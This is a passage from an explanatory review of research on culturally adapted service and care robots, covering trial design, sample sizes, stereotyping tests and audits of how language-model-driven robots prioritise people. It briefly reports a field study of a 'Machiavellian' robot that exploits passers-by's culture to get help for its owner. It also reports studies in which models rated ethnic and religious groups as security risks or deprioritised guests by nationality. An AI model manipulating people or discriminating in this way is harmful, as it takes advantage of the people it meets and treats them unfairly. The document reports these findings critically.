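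The accent also made the robot harder to understand, but that alone probably doesn't explain the low ratings, because English speakers had just as much trouble understanding it and still rated both versions equally competent (3.60 and 3.61). The accent may have made the Germans think of a compatriot with poor English, or of a badly made German product. The two versions also used different synthetic voices, "Joey" and "Hans", so some viewers may have disliked the Hans voice for reasons unrelated to its accent. A hotel in Munich that wants its robot to match German guests would do better to have it speak German than English with a German accent.

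Users may prefer a culturally adapted robot without rating it more highly. Obremski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Syrian participants saw a robot with either Arab or German habits of smiling, holding its head and making eye contact. The participants partly preferred the Arab version, but their ratings of the two versions for trust, likeability and safety did not differ significantly.

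### What recent care studies add

Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced more evidence about what people want from care robots than about whether adapted robots help them. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (2026) cites work by Lima and colleagues on conversational robots for people with dementia in India. These robots needed adapted language and had to account for the family's role in decisions. The paper also cites Ahmad and colleagues, who found that acceptance in Pakistan depended on Urdu, religious sensitivity and familiar ways of interacting.

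A trial should test cultural adaptations separately. If a robot speaks Urdu, avoids religious offence and consults the family all at once, a good result could be due entirely to the language. Speaking Urdu is a more basic requirement than bowing at the right angle, because a resident who can't understand the robot gets nothing from it. Translation doesn't need a trial to justify it. Consulting the family does, because it changes who has a say in a resident's care, and she may not want her children to decide for her.

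### Choosing what to compare

The experiments on greetings, distance and advice all compare manners that fit the user's culture with manners that fit another one. But a hotel can also give its robot plain, polite manners and use them with everybody. A sound test therefore needs at least four versions of the robot:

- a generic one with the site's usual manners
- a matched one with the group default for the user's culture
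- a mismatched one with the group default for another culture
- a personalised one that learns from the user

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guests rate their comfort at 60 out of 100 with the mismatched robot, 70 with the generic one, 72 with the matched one and 78 with the personalised one. An experiment with only matched and mismatched robots would find a difference of 12 points and overstate the case for group defaults, because 10 of those points come from avoiding the wrong manners, which the generic robot does without any information about the guest. Matching the guest's culture adds only 2 points to the generic robot's score, while personalisation adds 8, so the hotel would do better to spend its money on personalisation.

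The comparison is fair only if the generic robot is as good as the others apart from cultural adaptation. It should have the same voice, as many topics to talk about and the same amount of testing. In a care home, it could greet everyone with a nod, ask about music, food and family, and offer as many songs and videos as the matched robot.

Researchers could compare two personalised robots, one that starts from the resident's group default and one that starts from the generic manners, to test whether a group default is worth having once the robot can learn. If the first robot is better at first but the two are equally good after a few days, the group default is only worth having for short stays. Both robots in CARESSES personalised their behaviour, but they differed in too many other ways for researchers to isolate the effect of the group default.

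The mismatched robot raises an ethical problem because it treats people in ways the researchers expect them to dislike. The CARESSES team avoided making its control robot so culturally incompetent that it might do harm. Mild mismatches are acceptable in a short laboratory session, where participants can leave and researchers can explain the mismatch afterwards. The other three versions are enough for a two-week trial in a frail resident's room.

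People from the culture a robot is meant to fit should judge its manners, as they should judge generated gestures. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI*, a study of robots whose accent and appearance suggested a nationality, compared people of that nationality with an international group, which is a good way to see whether insiders and outsiders disagree. The sample should also include people who have moved between countries. If Trovato and colleagues had recorded only nationality, they could not have separated the results for Egyptians who knew Japan from those for other Egyptians.

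The people who rate participants' reactions should not know which version of the robot each participant met. For example, an assistant could count frowns and backward steps from a video that shows only the participant and leaves out the robot's voice. At the end, researchers should ask participants what they think the study was about, because those who guessed that it concerned their culture may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

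### Measuring more than liking

Most experiments ask people how much they like a robot, but people can like a robot that doesn't help them. At a conference desk, researchers can record whether guests find the right hall, how often they have to repeat a question and whether they turn to a human receptionist afterwards. They can also measure how far people step back or forward when the robot approaches, which is a better guide to comfortable distance than a questionnaire. In a care home, a simple measure is how much of the available time residents choose to spend with the robot, especially once the novelty has worn off.

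The burden a robot places on people other than its user also matters. A robot that cheers up a resident but needs a nurse to restart it every hour may leave the care home worse off overall. The planned outcomes in the CARESSES protocol included the burden on informal caregivers, such as relatives.

Whether users follow a robot's advice needs particular care as a measure of benefit, because following advice helps them only if the advice is good. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a robot is more persuasive in a culturally familiar style. A better experiment would include some wrong advice. The matched style helps people if it makes them accept more good advice and no more bad advice. If they accept more of both, the robot has become more persuasive without helping them judge the advice.

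*A Machiavellian robot in the wild* describes a field study of a robot that exploits the culture of passers-by to get more help from them. The extra help benefits the robot's owner, but the passers-by give up their time. Researchers running this kind of experiment should also ask the passers-by afterwards whether they were glad to have helped.

Researchers should choose one main outcome before they start and publish that choice. CARESSES registered its trial in advance, but with 12 outcomes in each comparison, readers can't easily tell a real effect from a chance result. Researchers should still report the other outcomes, because a robot might, for instance, improve mood while making some residents feel that it treats them only as Indian. But they should treat those results as hypotheses to test in the next trial.

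### How many people a test needs

The number of people a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the effect that researchers want to be able to find. They usually express this effect, *d*, in standard deviations. Suppose they compare two equally large groups, use the usual 5% threshold for significance and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people per group is then about

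*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | Total for four versions of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 100 |
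| 1.2 | 11 | 44 |

An effect of about 0.3 is a reasonable target for cultural adaptation. The two CARESSES robots differed by 0.33 on a direct question about perceived cultural competence, and any effect on wellbeing is probably smaller.

With 11 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is about 20 points on the emotional wellbeing scale. The adapted group in CARESSES started at 83 out of 100, so its score could have risen by at most 17 points.

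If the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, a trial of this size had only about a 10% chance of finding it. The lack of a significant difference between the two robots is therefore weak evidence that adaptation doesn't work. A significant difference would have overstated the effect, because with groups this small, the observed difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations to count as significant, three times the true effect in this example. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory and call for larger ones.

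Adjusting for each person's score at the start, as the researchers did, reduces the number of people a trial needs. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), a trial needs about 89 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3. With the same correlation, a trial with 11 people per group could detect an effect of about 0.85, which is still far larger than a better greeting is likely to produce.

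Testing whether adaptation helps Indian residents more than English ones also takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. CARESSES, with 15 English and 15 Indian residents spread over three groups, was far too small to answer this question.

Large trials in care homes are expensive. CARESSES found about four willing and suitable residents per home, so a trial with two groups of 175 would need nearly 90 homes. The project had only two robots, and at two weeks per resident they would take almost seven years to complete the trial. Twenty robots could complete it in 35 weeks. Several universities working together could run a trial on that scale, but most single projects could not.

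A study also needs fewer participants if everyone meets both versions in random order, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5 (again an invented figure), 88 participants in total are enough to detect an effect of 0.3, compared with 350 in separate groups. This design suits short encounters such as greetings. It works less well in a care home, where a resident's conversation with the first robot, perhaps about her late husband, will affect how she responds to the second.

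Hotels can collect data much faster. A robot that greets 100 guests a day could switch between four versions at random and reach 700 guests in a week. But if the hotel is testing manners for Japanese guests and only one guest in ten is Japanese, it will need ten weeks to reach 700 of them. It also has to know who is Japanese before the greeting. It should learn this from the guests themselves, for example through an optional question at booking. Guests who answer may care more about culturally adapted manners than those who don't, so the result would apply only to guests who answer.

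## Finding and reducing stereotyped behaviour

A culturally adapted robot can make Japanese guests more comfortable on average and still stereotype some of them. A trial that compares average scores won't reveal this, so developers need separate tests for stereotyping. They also need to know what causes the stereotyping, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

### How a false picture arises

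Sometimes the data come from unrepresentative people. The proactive robot shopkeeper learned from one enthusiastic salesman how to respond to silence, and several gesture models learned from TED speakers, who gesture more than a receptionist would. Recording a wider range of people corrects this.

Outsiders' descriptions distort in a different way. The Cultural Atlas explains other countries to Australians, and such a guide naturally concentrates on what its readers would find unfamiliar. Even if every statement in it is accurate, it can exaggerate how much a country differs from Australia, because it leaves out most of what the two share. Other descriptions were once accurate but no longer are. For example, a table of preferred distances from before the pandemic would have been badly out of date by 2021.

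A model trained on good data can still misrepresent a group if it always outputs the most common behaviour, because it then treats a habit of 60% of people as everyone's. Even an accurate description of a group becomes false when the robot applies it to someone it doesn't fit, such as the British wedding guest in a sari.

Suppose that in 2026 a care robot raises the Second World War with an 80-year-old British man. The topic might have been reasonable in 1995, when an 80-year-old resident had been 24 at the outbreak of war, but this man was born after it ended. If the robot raises the war as something he would remember, its picture of his age group is outdated. But the war may still be a popular topic with British men of his age. The robot's mistake would then be to apply an accurate generalisation to a man whose father may have come home from the war badly traumatised. Because the robot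 chose the topic only from his nationality, its main failure is applying a label to someone it does not fit. Newer data about Britain would make the mistake rarer but wouldn't prevent it.

Asking first helps less here than with breakfast, because asking "Do you like talking about the war?" already raises the subject. A robot should bring up painful topics only after the user or a relative has mentioned them. It could start by asking what the user would like to talk about.

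### Why accuracy scores reward the stereotype

In an invented example, 60% of a group prefer a bow, 40% prefer a nod, and nothing the robot can see shows who prefers which. The table compares three ways the robot could greet them.

| What the robot does (invented figures) | Right overall | Right for those who prefer a bow | Right for those who prefer a nod | Guests who get a bow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
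| Always bows | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Bows to a random 60% | 52% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Asks, and misunderstands 5% of answers | 95% | 95% | 95% | 59% |

As with the silent customers in the camera shop, a robot that chooses at random is right for only 52 people in 100, eight fewer than a robot that treats everybody alike. The random robot reproduces the group's variety exactly, but a developer who compares the two by accuracy will choose the one that stereotypes.

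Asking guests what they prefer is much more accurate than either alternative. It would be more accurate than always bowing even if the robot misunderstood more than a third of the answers. If only half the guests answered and the robot bowed to the rest, it would still be right for about 78% of all guests, provided that those who answered had typical preferences.

Developers can also score the model on probabilities instead of counting correct greetings. The model states the probability that each guest wants a bow, and its error is the average squared difference between that probability and what the guest wanted, with a bow counted as 1 and a nod as 0. If 60% of guests want a bow, a model that states 60% for everybody has an error of 0.24, and one that states 100% has an error of 0.40. This score rewards the model for expressing uncertainty when it can't tell which greeting a guest wants.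 The robot still has to act, but a stated probability of 60% gives it a reason to ask the guest.

Language models show the same conflict between accuracy and variety. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 people had answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey. The models received either no information about the person, a profile (with details such as age, education, occupation and continent), or an invented conversation in which someone with that profile asked for advice. The researchers checked whether each prediction was closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. This would happen about 50% of the time if a model replaced each person's answers with those of another member of the same group.

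With a profile, GPT-5.1 pulled people towards the middle of their group 80.8% of the time. The profile made its predictions only slightly more accurate, raising their average correlation with people's real answers from 0.58 to 0.61. In both model families with a small and a large version, the larger one made better use of profiles and pulled more people towards the middle. One small model pulled 69.4% of people towards the middle even though the profile made its predictions worse.

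Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. When a model knows only someone's age, job and continent, its best guess is usually an answer near the middle of the group. The guess does harm when a robot acts as if it were known to be true of that person.

Replacing the profile with a conversation cut GPT-5.1's figure to 32.4%. This is well below 50%, so most predictions were further from the group's typical answers than the people themselves were. Accuracy also fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, slightly below its level with no information, so some of the added variety was probably error. The conversations were about careers and investments, so they may have revealed little about people's values.

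### How a wrong guess confirms itself

A robot that learns from its user should eventually correct a wrong guess, but it can also collect evidence that seems to support the guess. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) list biased user models among the main risks of personalised robots and follow such risks through six stages, from design and data collection to the end of the robot's use. They also argue that people may notice a robot's adaptations more than a screen's and more readily take them as intentional or caring. A resident may therefore go along with a topic out of politeness, which the robot would record as interest.

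The robot's own choices can make this worse. In an invented example, the robot estimates from a British resident's group that he will accept talk about the war 60% of the time and talk about gardening 40% of the time. In fact, he accepts the war 50% of the time and would accept gardening 80% of the time. The robot always offers the topic with the higher estimate. As he responds, its estimate for the war falls towards the correct 50%. Unless he refuses several times in a row early on, that estimate stays above 40%, so the robot never offers gardening and never learns that its estimate for gardening is too low.

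A designer looking at this record would see a robot that had learned from its user and a resident who often accepted its suggestions. The simplest remedy is to make the robot suggest something else regularly, perhaps one time in five, although the resident would get a few unwelcome suggestions. He could also choose from a list of topics on the screen, but Andriella and colleagues point out that leaving the settings to users disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to change them.

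### Discrimination by robots that use language models

Stereotypes in a robot's general-purpose model can affect how it classifies people as well as its manners. In 2022, Hundt and colleagues tested an existing robot program that used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. The program was less likely to identify pictures of Black people as "human" than pictures of other people, and it chose women as "doctors" significantly less often than men. The experiment covered only a few tasks, which were unlike the work of a service robot.

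Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested tasks closer to that work. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, sentences such as "When interacting with a German person, I will stand at a distance that is", followed by a choice of close, moderate or far. They changed only the description of the person, which covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities of the options. Other tasks included choosing a facial expression, judging how much to trust someone, guessing how clean their room was, rating them as a security risk and setting their priority in a rescue. In some, the model chose between two people, such as which of two hotel guests to help with luggage.

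GPT-3.5 chose a sad face for blind, paralysed and Palestinian people, and low trust for blind and paralysed people. Mistral chose disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people and fear for Arab people, and it rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. In the luggage task, GPT-3.5 was on average 36 percentage points more likely to help a guest from Britain, the United States or Australia than one from another country, so a hotel that used it to decide whom to serve first would have made most other guests wait longer.

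GPT-3.5's output changed with the word used for a group, even when the group was the same. It predicted a dirty room for someone described as "Gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, but not for someone described as "Romani". It ranked helping a White guest ahead of helping an African American one, but helping a Black guest ahead of helping a White one. No real difference between groups could explain this, so the model was responding to associations with the words.

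More specific descriptions could also make the output worse. "Iraqi" led to harmful choices more often than "Middle Eastern", and "trans woman" produced an association with dirtiness that "woman" did not. Azeem and colleagues call this a "paradox of inclusion", because a robot that lets people describe themselves precisely may treat them worse than one that offers only a few broad categories. The pattern did not always hold, as Mistral rated "Middle Eastern" as a higher security risk than "Iraqi". Specific terms may do worse because rarer words appear in fewer kinds of text. If much of the English text about Iraqis is about war, a model will mostly associate "Iraqi" with war.

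A profile that replaces nationality with finer groups, such as region, religion and gender identity, describes a person better, but each added word can also trigger a stereotype in the language model that reads the profile.

The study has limits. The prompts told the model almost nothing except the person's identity, and the researchers decided which options counted as harmful. They counted "far" as harmful, for example, although some people prefer more distance. King's College London announced the study's journal publication in November 2025 (*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*), but the two models in the discrimination tests date from 2022 and 2023. Azeem and colleagues can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 part, because OpenAI has withdrawn the access it required.

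The problem persists in newer models. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested whether models driving a vehicle would give way to different pedestrians. Most of the language models gave way less often to disabled people, and models working from images reproduced a skin-tone bias that researchers have also found in American drivers.

### Four tests for stereotyping

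The first test is to show the robot the same video of a guest approaching, with the same words, and vary only the stated nationality, including a run with none stated. The developer then compares the robot's distance, greeting, waiting time and order of service across the runs. If the robot chooses between two people, each pair should appear in both orders, as in the experiments by Azeem and colleagues, because a model may favour whoever comes first. Two names for the same group should also produce the same behaviour. This test takes little work, but it misses stereotypes that names, accents or clothes trigger.

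A difference in behaviour between labels isn't always a stereotype, so the developer should compare it with a measured difference between people. The fuzzy-logic system from 2018, for example, exaggerated the gap between German and Arab distances by about half. But nationality shouldn't affect a security rating or a place in the queue at all.

A second test measures how much the robot's behaviour varies within a group. If people from one country prefer distances that typically vary by 25 cm around their average (an invented figure), a robot that uses one distance for all of them shows no variation. Every group default fails this test at the first meeting, so the test becomes informative only after a week of personalisation, when the robot's distances should vary about as much as people's preferences do. Each distance must also suit the person it is used with, because random variation would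 pass the test without helping anyone.

To find stereotypes in what a robot says, the developer can compare many answers written for the same nationality. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) measures how similar a model's stories for one nationality are to each other and to its stories for other nationalities. The second comparison is necessary because a model may use the same plot for every nationality, which is not a stereotype of any one country.

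The comparison with real people should include groups whose members disagree with each other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey question on which 52% of Chinese respondents chose the lowest answer on the scale. A model that gives nearly everyone similar answers can come fairly close to the Chinese results on such a question even if it has learned little about China.

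The third test is to check the results for minorities within the group separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a greeting suits 80% of 900 guests from a country's majority but only 40% of 100 guests from a minority. The overall figure is 76%, which looks fine. The developer also needs enough people from the minority, because a result of 40% could be off by about 30 points in either direction with ten people, and by about 10 points with 100. Finding 100 by choosing guests at random would mean recruiting about 1,000, so it is better to recruit people from the minority directly.

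Bias can also depend on a combination of characteristics. In the study by Azeem and colleagues, Mistral gave a probability of about 50% that a Black autistic man's room was dirty, but about 20% for a White autistic man's. Testing ethnicity and disability only separately could miss this difference. But ten nationalities, five religions and four age groups already make 200 combinations, so developers have to choose which to test, starting with those found among the people the robot will meet.

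This test requires the sensitive information that a carefully designed robot avoids collecting. Paid volunteers can provide it with explicit consent, and the developer can keep it out of the robot's records. Recruiters who select volunteers by passport will miss the stateless people whom Ornelas and colleagues worry about.

### Who should judge

The last test is to have members of the group judge the robot. Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheap, but it may not take culture into account. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, tested 13 language models for six kinds of bad behaviour, including implicit stereotyping, in which a model's choices or stories rest on an unstated assumption about a group. One model wrote the test situations. Another, Gemini 3 Flash, played the user in a conversation with the model under test and scored the result from 1 to 10.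 The researchers ran the tests first without a cultural setting and then in settings from 12 countries, with topics from work, health and family life.

GPT-4o scored 2.89 for stereotyping without a cultural setting, which suggests a minor problem, but it averaged 5.45 across the 12 countries. A model has little opportunity to stereotype people from a country that the test never mentions, so a low score on such a test doesn't show that a robot is safe to use in Lagos or Manila. The 2.89 comes from only nine conversations, and the true difference between the two scores could plausibly be from 0.5 to 4.3 points. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4o.

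People from different countries also disagreed about what counts as stereotyping. Ayad and colleagues showed short conversations to 60 people, five from each country. When a model invoked a stereotype, most raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said it was stereotyping, while those from the other countries said it was doing so only partly or not at all. With five raters per country, three people can decide a country's verdict, and a language model had written the reasons accompanying each possible answer. The results therefore don't establish a Pakistani or Nigerian standard, but they do rule out using a panel from one country for a robot sold in all of them.

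The model that scored the main experiment agreed with the human majority in 67.7% of cases. As a group, the candidate judges changed their verdicts between countries less than people did, so they tended to apply one middling standard everywhere. Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, tested models on American, Dutch and Chinese stereotypes. The models identified stereotypes too often and did not reliably take the culture into account, though prompts in languages other than English seemed to help. Some of GPT-4o's higher score could therefore come from a judge that is more likely to report a stereotype whenever a conversation mentions a country. Human ratings of a sample of the conversations, with and without a country, would show whether this is the case.

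Human judges can't review everything a robot might do, so developers have to decide what the judges see first. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander and Licamele (2026) collected 506 everyday decisions in which models showed bias and had 500 people compare them two at a time and choose which more urgently needed review. Each person made only about 16 choices. A hotel could do the same with its robot's decisions, as long as it also reports the choices of small groups separately, so that the majority doesn't decide which of a minority's problems matter.

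Members of the group should see the robot in person or on video, because a written description leaves out its pauses and movements. They should also be free to reject the idea of an adapted greeting. If they can choose only between two kinds of bow, they can't tell the developer that guests would prefer a nod.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the label from the model's input. In the pedestrian study, models yielded more often on average when they had no information about who was crossing. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) argues for protecting private details in the same way when robots plan routes. One of its example users is "Mary, 55 years old, American", and a robot doesn't need her nationality to find a room.

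Removing the label also removes information that may help the user. A robot that doesn't know someone uses a wheelchair may direct them to the stairs. Azeem and colleagues therefore reject identical treatment as a general solution, and in their rescue task it could be fair to give people at greater risk higher priority. The robot should therefore record what the person needs, such as a route without steps, but not the identity from which it might have guessed that need.

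Filtering is also difficult because demographic information can reach the robot in several ways. Staff may tell it to take "the Chinese customer's" order, and some programs that describe camera images mention people's demographic characteristics without being asked. Each mention the filter misses can bring the stereotype back, but a filter that is too strict might delete a guest's own statement that she keeps kosher.

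More varied recordings correct a sample that was too narrow, but they cost money and take up the time of people from small communities, who may already be getting requests from many researchers. The recordings also go out of date, so developers should budget for repeating at least part of the collection every few years, or sooner after a change as large as the pandemic.

Choosing greetings at random in the right proportions lowers accuracy by eight points in the bowing example. It also makes the robot unpredictable, and a guest who gets a bow on Monday and a nod on Tuesday may wonder what she did wrong. Random choice is hard to defend when the robot could ask guests which greeting they prefer.

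Asking guests about their preferences takes a few seconds and some attention from each of them. A traveller who has to answer every robot she meets may prefer an occasional wrong greeting. The robot should ask only where a wrong guess would matter and preferences vary widely, and otherwise follow the site's usual manners.

A hotel can also limit a language model to tasks for which it has passed these tests, as Azeem and colleagues suggest. The robot might then phrase answers about breakfast but not help decide whom to serve first. It would be less impressive in a demonstration, and staff would have to make more decisions themselves.

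### Leaving culture out does not make a robot neutral

People who favour cultural adaptation reasonably reply that a robot trained without culture-specific data still follows the majority culture in its training data, like the delivery robot that keeps right in Singapore. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of language models' output, describes how models tend to reflect the values of English-speaking countries and to portray non-Western cultures more simply.

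*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured this tendency by giving models survey questions and calculating how far their answers were from those of six countries. When the prompt named no country, GPT-5's answers were 87 points from the American ones and 255 from the Japanese ones. The answers from DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, were 52 points from the American ones and 258 from the Chinese ones.

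Avoiding the subject of culture doesn't remove stereotypes either. Shen and colleagues gave twelve models 1,000 culturally neutral sentences, and their detection program classed 57.6% of LLaMA-3-70B's responses as stereotypical. The program may well have flagged too many responses, as other models do, but the rate differed greatly between model families, so the choice of model matters.

Developers can't avoid choosing a culture by leaving the label out, as the reply says, but adding the label doesn't always give them the culture they want. When the prompt named Japan, DeepSeek's distance from the Japanese answers fell from 252 points to 98. GPT-5's distance from the American answers rose from 87 points to 318, but its distance from the Japanese ones barely changed (from 255 to 253). When the prompt named Iran, GPT-5 came no closer to the Iranian answers, but its distance from the Chinese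 ones fell from 237 points to 84.

A robot that used GPT-5 in this way would stop behaving like an American without behaving like a Japanese person, and its developers might take the change as proof that the adaptation had worked. They should measure how far the model's answers are from local people's answers before and after adding a label, and keep the label only if it brings them closer. A hotel in Osaka can also have its own staff and guests correct the robot's ordinary manners, and then have the robot use the corrected manners with everyone until a guest asks for something else. This avoids both the American default and guesses about each guest.

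## Deciding which local norms a robot should not follow

Suppose the staff of a busy shop usually serve well-dressed customers first, and a developer records them accurately for several months. A robot trained on the recordings will also serve well-dressed customers first. More varied recordings won't remove the habit, because the data don't misrepresent anyone. The developer has to decide whether the robot should do what the staff do.

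Recordings can show that people follow a norm, but that is not always enough reason for a robot to follow it. It is nearly enough when the norm is which side of a corridor to use, because a robot that keeps left gets in the way if everyone else keeps right. Bowing to a guest is worth copying only if she likes it, and the fact that other people bow is only evidence that she might.

Letting one guest skip a queue makes others wait longer. If each guest takes three minutes, moving a celebrity from tenth place to first saves her 27 minutes and makes each of the nine people ahead of her wait three minutes longer, also 27 minutes in total. The fact that the hotel has always done this doesn't give those nine people a reason to accept it.

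Treating people differently can be fair. A person who can't stand for long has a good claim to an earlier turn, whatever the local custom. But age and status are poor indicators of need, since some 70-year-olds can stand for hours and some 30-year-olds can't.

### How the audit worked

Ng and Kasneci tested how language models choose whom a robot helps first. Their nine scenarios cover three kinds of choice (a larger or smaller group, a younger or older person, a person of higher or lower status) in care, education and public services. In one, a robot can give a post-surgery therapy session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. In another, a companion robot has ten minutes for either an autistic child or a grandparent with dementia. In a third, a hotel robot has to clear a way through smoke for either three wheelchair users or one. The harm is similar whichever side goes without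 help, and the model has to pick one.

Each of the nine scenarios came in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four versions of the prompt in each language. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) answered every version 100 times, for a total of 57,600 choices. The appendix lists the DeepSeek model as "deepseek-chat", the identifier DeepSeek used at the time for V3, so the results labelled R1 may be V3's.

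For comparison, Ng and Kasneci used national results from the Moral Machine experiment. Its researchers had estimated for each country how much more likely people were to spare, for example, the larger group than the smaller one. The project's website rescales these estimates across 117 countries:

score = (country's preference − weakest preference) / (strongest preference − weakest preference)

| Preference | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
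|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger person | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

A score of 0 means a country has the weakest preference of those ranked, not that its people are indifferent. Japan scores 0 for sparing the larger group, yet people there were 37 percentage points more likely to spare it than the smaller group, choosing it about 69% of the time. A score of 0.5 is the midpoint between the two extremes. Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median country, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

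These scores are on a different scale from the models' choices, so the audit compares only the order of the countries. It uses Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of countries. A pair is concordant if the country with the stronger human preference also has the higher share of choices from the model, discordant if the order is reversed, and tied if the shares are equal. Then

tau = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + tied)

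Suppose a model helps the larger group first in 95 of 100 runs for the United States, 80 for Mexico, 85 for China and 60 for Japan (these numbers are invented). Five of the six pairs of countries are in the right order and one (Mexico and China) is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the model helped the larger group first every time in all four countries, every pair would be tied and tau would be 0.

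### What the models did

Over all 864 pairs, tau was +0.086, which means the models put only about 74 more pairs in the right order than in the wrong one. Mistral Large scored +0.315, and the other three models scored between −0.051 and +0.069.

The audit also examined 576 cells, each combining one model, scenario, prompt and country. In 163 of them, the model showed no net difference between that country and the others. In 143 of those 163, it had chosen the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status all 100 times. This was most common with group size, where GPT-4o failed to distinguish the countries in 40 of its 48 cells.

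Ng and Kasneci count a cell as well calibrated if the model places the country in the right order relative to the others more often than not, and favours the same side as people in that country did. About 31% of the English and Spanish cells met both conditions, compared with about 18% of the Chinese and Japanese ones. Ng and Kasneci conclude that users outside the West may face a greater risk of miscalibration.

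The gap depends on the second condition. If only the order of the countries counts, Japanese does best at 44%, followed by Spanish at 40%, English at 39% and Chinese at 37%. Japan and China have low scores, so a model that ranks them correctly has to choose the larger group or the younger person less often there, and can easily drop below half. The English and Spanish results are also less impressive than they look. In 62 of the 90 well-calibrated cells, the model gave nearly the same answer every time and got the order right because its choices for other countries were lower, which requires no knowledge of Americans or Mexicans.

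The prompts made a large difference, but not always a helpful one.

| Prompt | Kendall's tau | Cells with the same answer all 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | +0.051 | 59% |
| Country named | +0.051 | 67% |
| Country named, with step-by-step reasoning | −0.079 | 27% |
| The same, with examples of local tendencies | +0.319 | 57% |

Reasoning made the models less rigid but no more accurate about the countries. The examples helped most, but they included statements that people in the country often tend to favour one side, worded to match the Moral Machine scores. Ng and Kasneci doubt that the models were merely following these statements, because GPT-4o did not improve and the results for group size got worse. However, models can follow such statements unevenly, and they tend to follow a norm in the prompt even when it is false. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the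 models understood the countries.

The most worrying results for a robot's owner have little to do with culture. In the American status scenarios, the DeepSeek model chose the higher-status person 3% of the time on average, while Gemini did so 90% of the time. A hotel that changed its model supplier could therefore change whether its robot favours higher-status guests without anyone deciding to. GPT-4o's preference also varied by scenario. It always helped the homeless patient before the chief executive in 9 of 16 cells, but always rebooked the celebrity before the ordinary traveller in 14 of 16.

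Some of these differences may come from the particular stories, since there was only one for each kind of choice and setting. In Chinese, the models mostly favoured the child over the grandparent, but they mostly favoured the older adult when a young adult and an older one with a degenerative illness both needed a benefit renewed. A person could reasonably make both choices. Kendall's tau also gives a difference between 97 and 98 choices the same weight as one between 10 and 90, although chance could easily produce the smaller one.

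The larger group, the younger person and the higher-status person were always option A, so a model that tends to pick the first option would seem to favour them. To check for this, Ng and Kasneci subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every result, and tau hardly changed. But subtracting the same amount everywhere leaves the countries in almost the same order, so the check was nearly certain to succeed. Swapping the two options in half the runs would have tested whether the model favoured the first option.

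All four models are now out of date. The audit ran in April 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models agree more closely with people's choices in the original crash dilemmas. Newer models might do better in the audit too, but results from crash dilemmas may not apply to a robot at a ticket desk.

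### Car crashes as a standard for queues

Ng and Kasneci assume that if people in a country strongly prefer to save the young in a crash, they will also strongly prefer to help them first at a service desk, but acknowledge that they can't verify this. People may well save a child from death and still expect the child to wait for a ticket. Someone always dies in the crash dilemmas, whereas a service robot can usually help the second person a few minutes later.

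The sample is another weakness. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *The Moral Machine experiment* that their participants chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They describe the participants as similar to the internet-connected, technically minded people who might buy a driverless car early. Such a sample probably includes few frail care home residents.

The survey also gave people no way to choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% wanted the car to save women, but when other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. In another experiment, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people,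 over one that also considered age, sex and status.

In a reply printed alongside Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in a further experiment, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 84.7% still wanted the car to ignore status.

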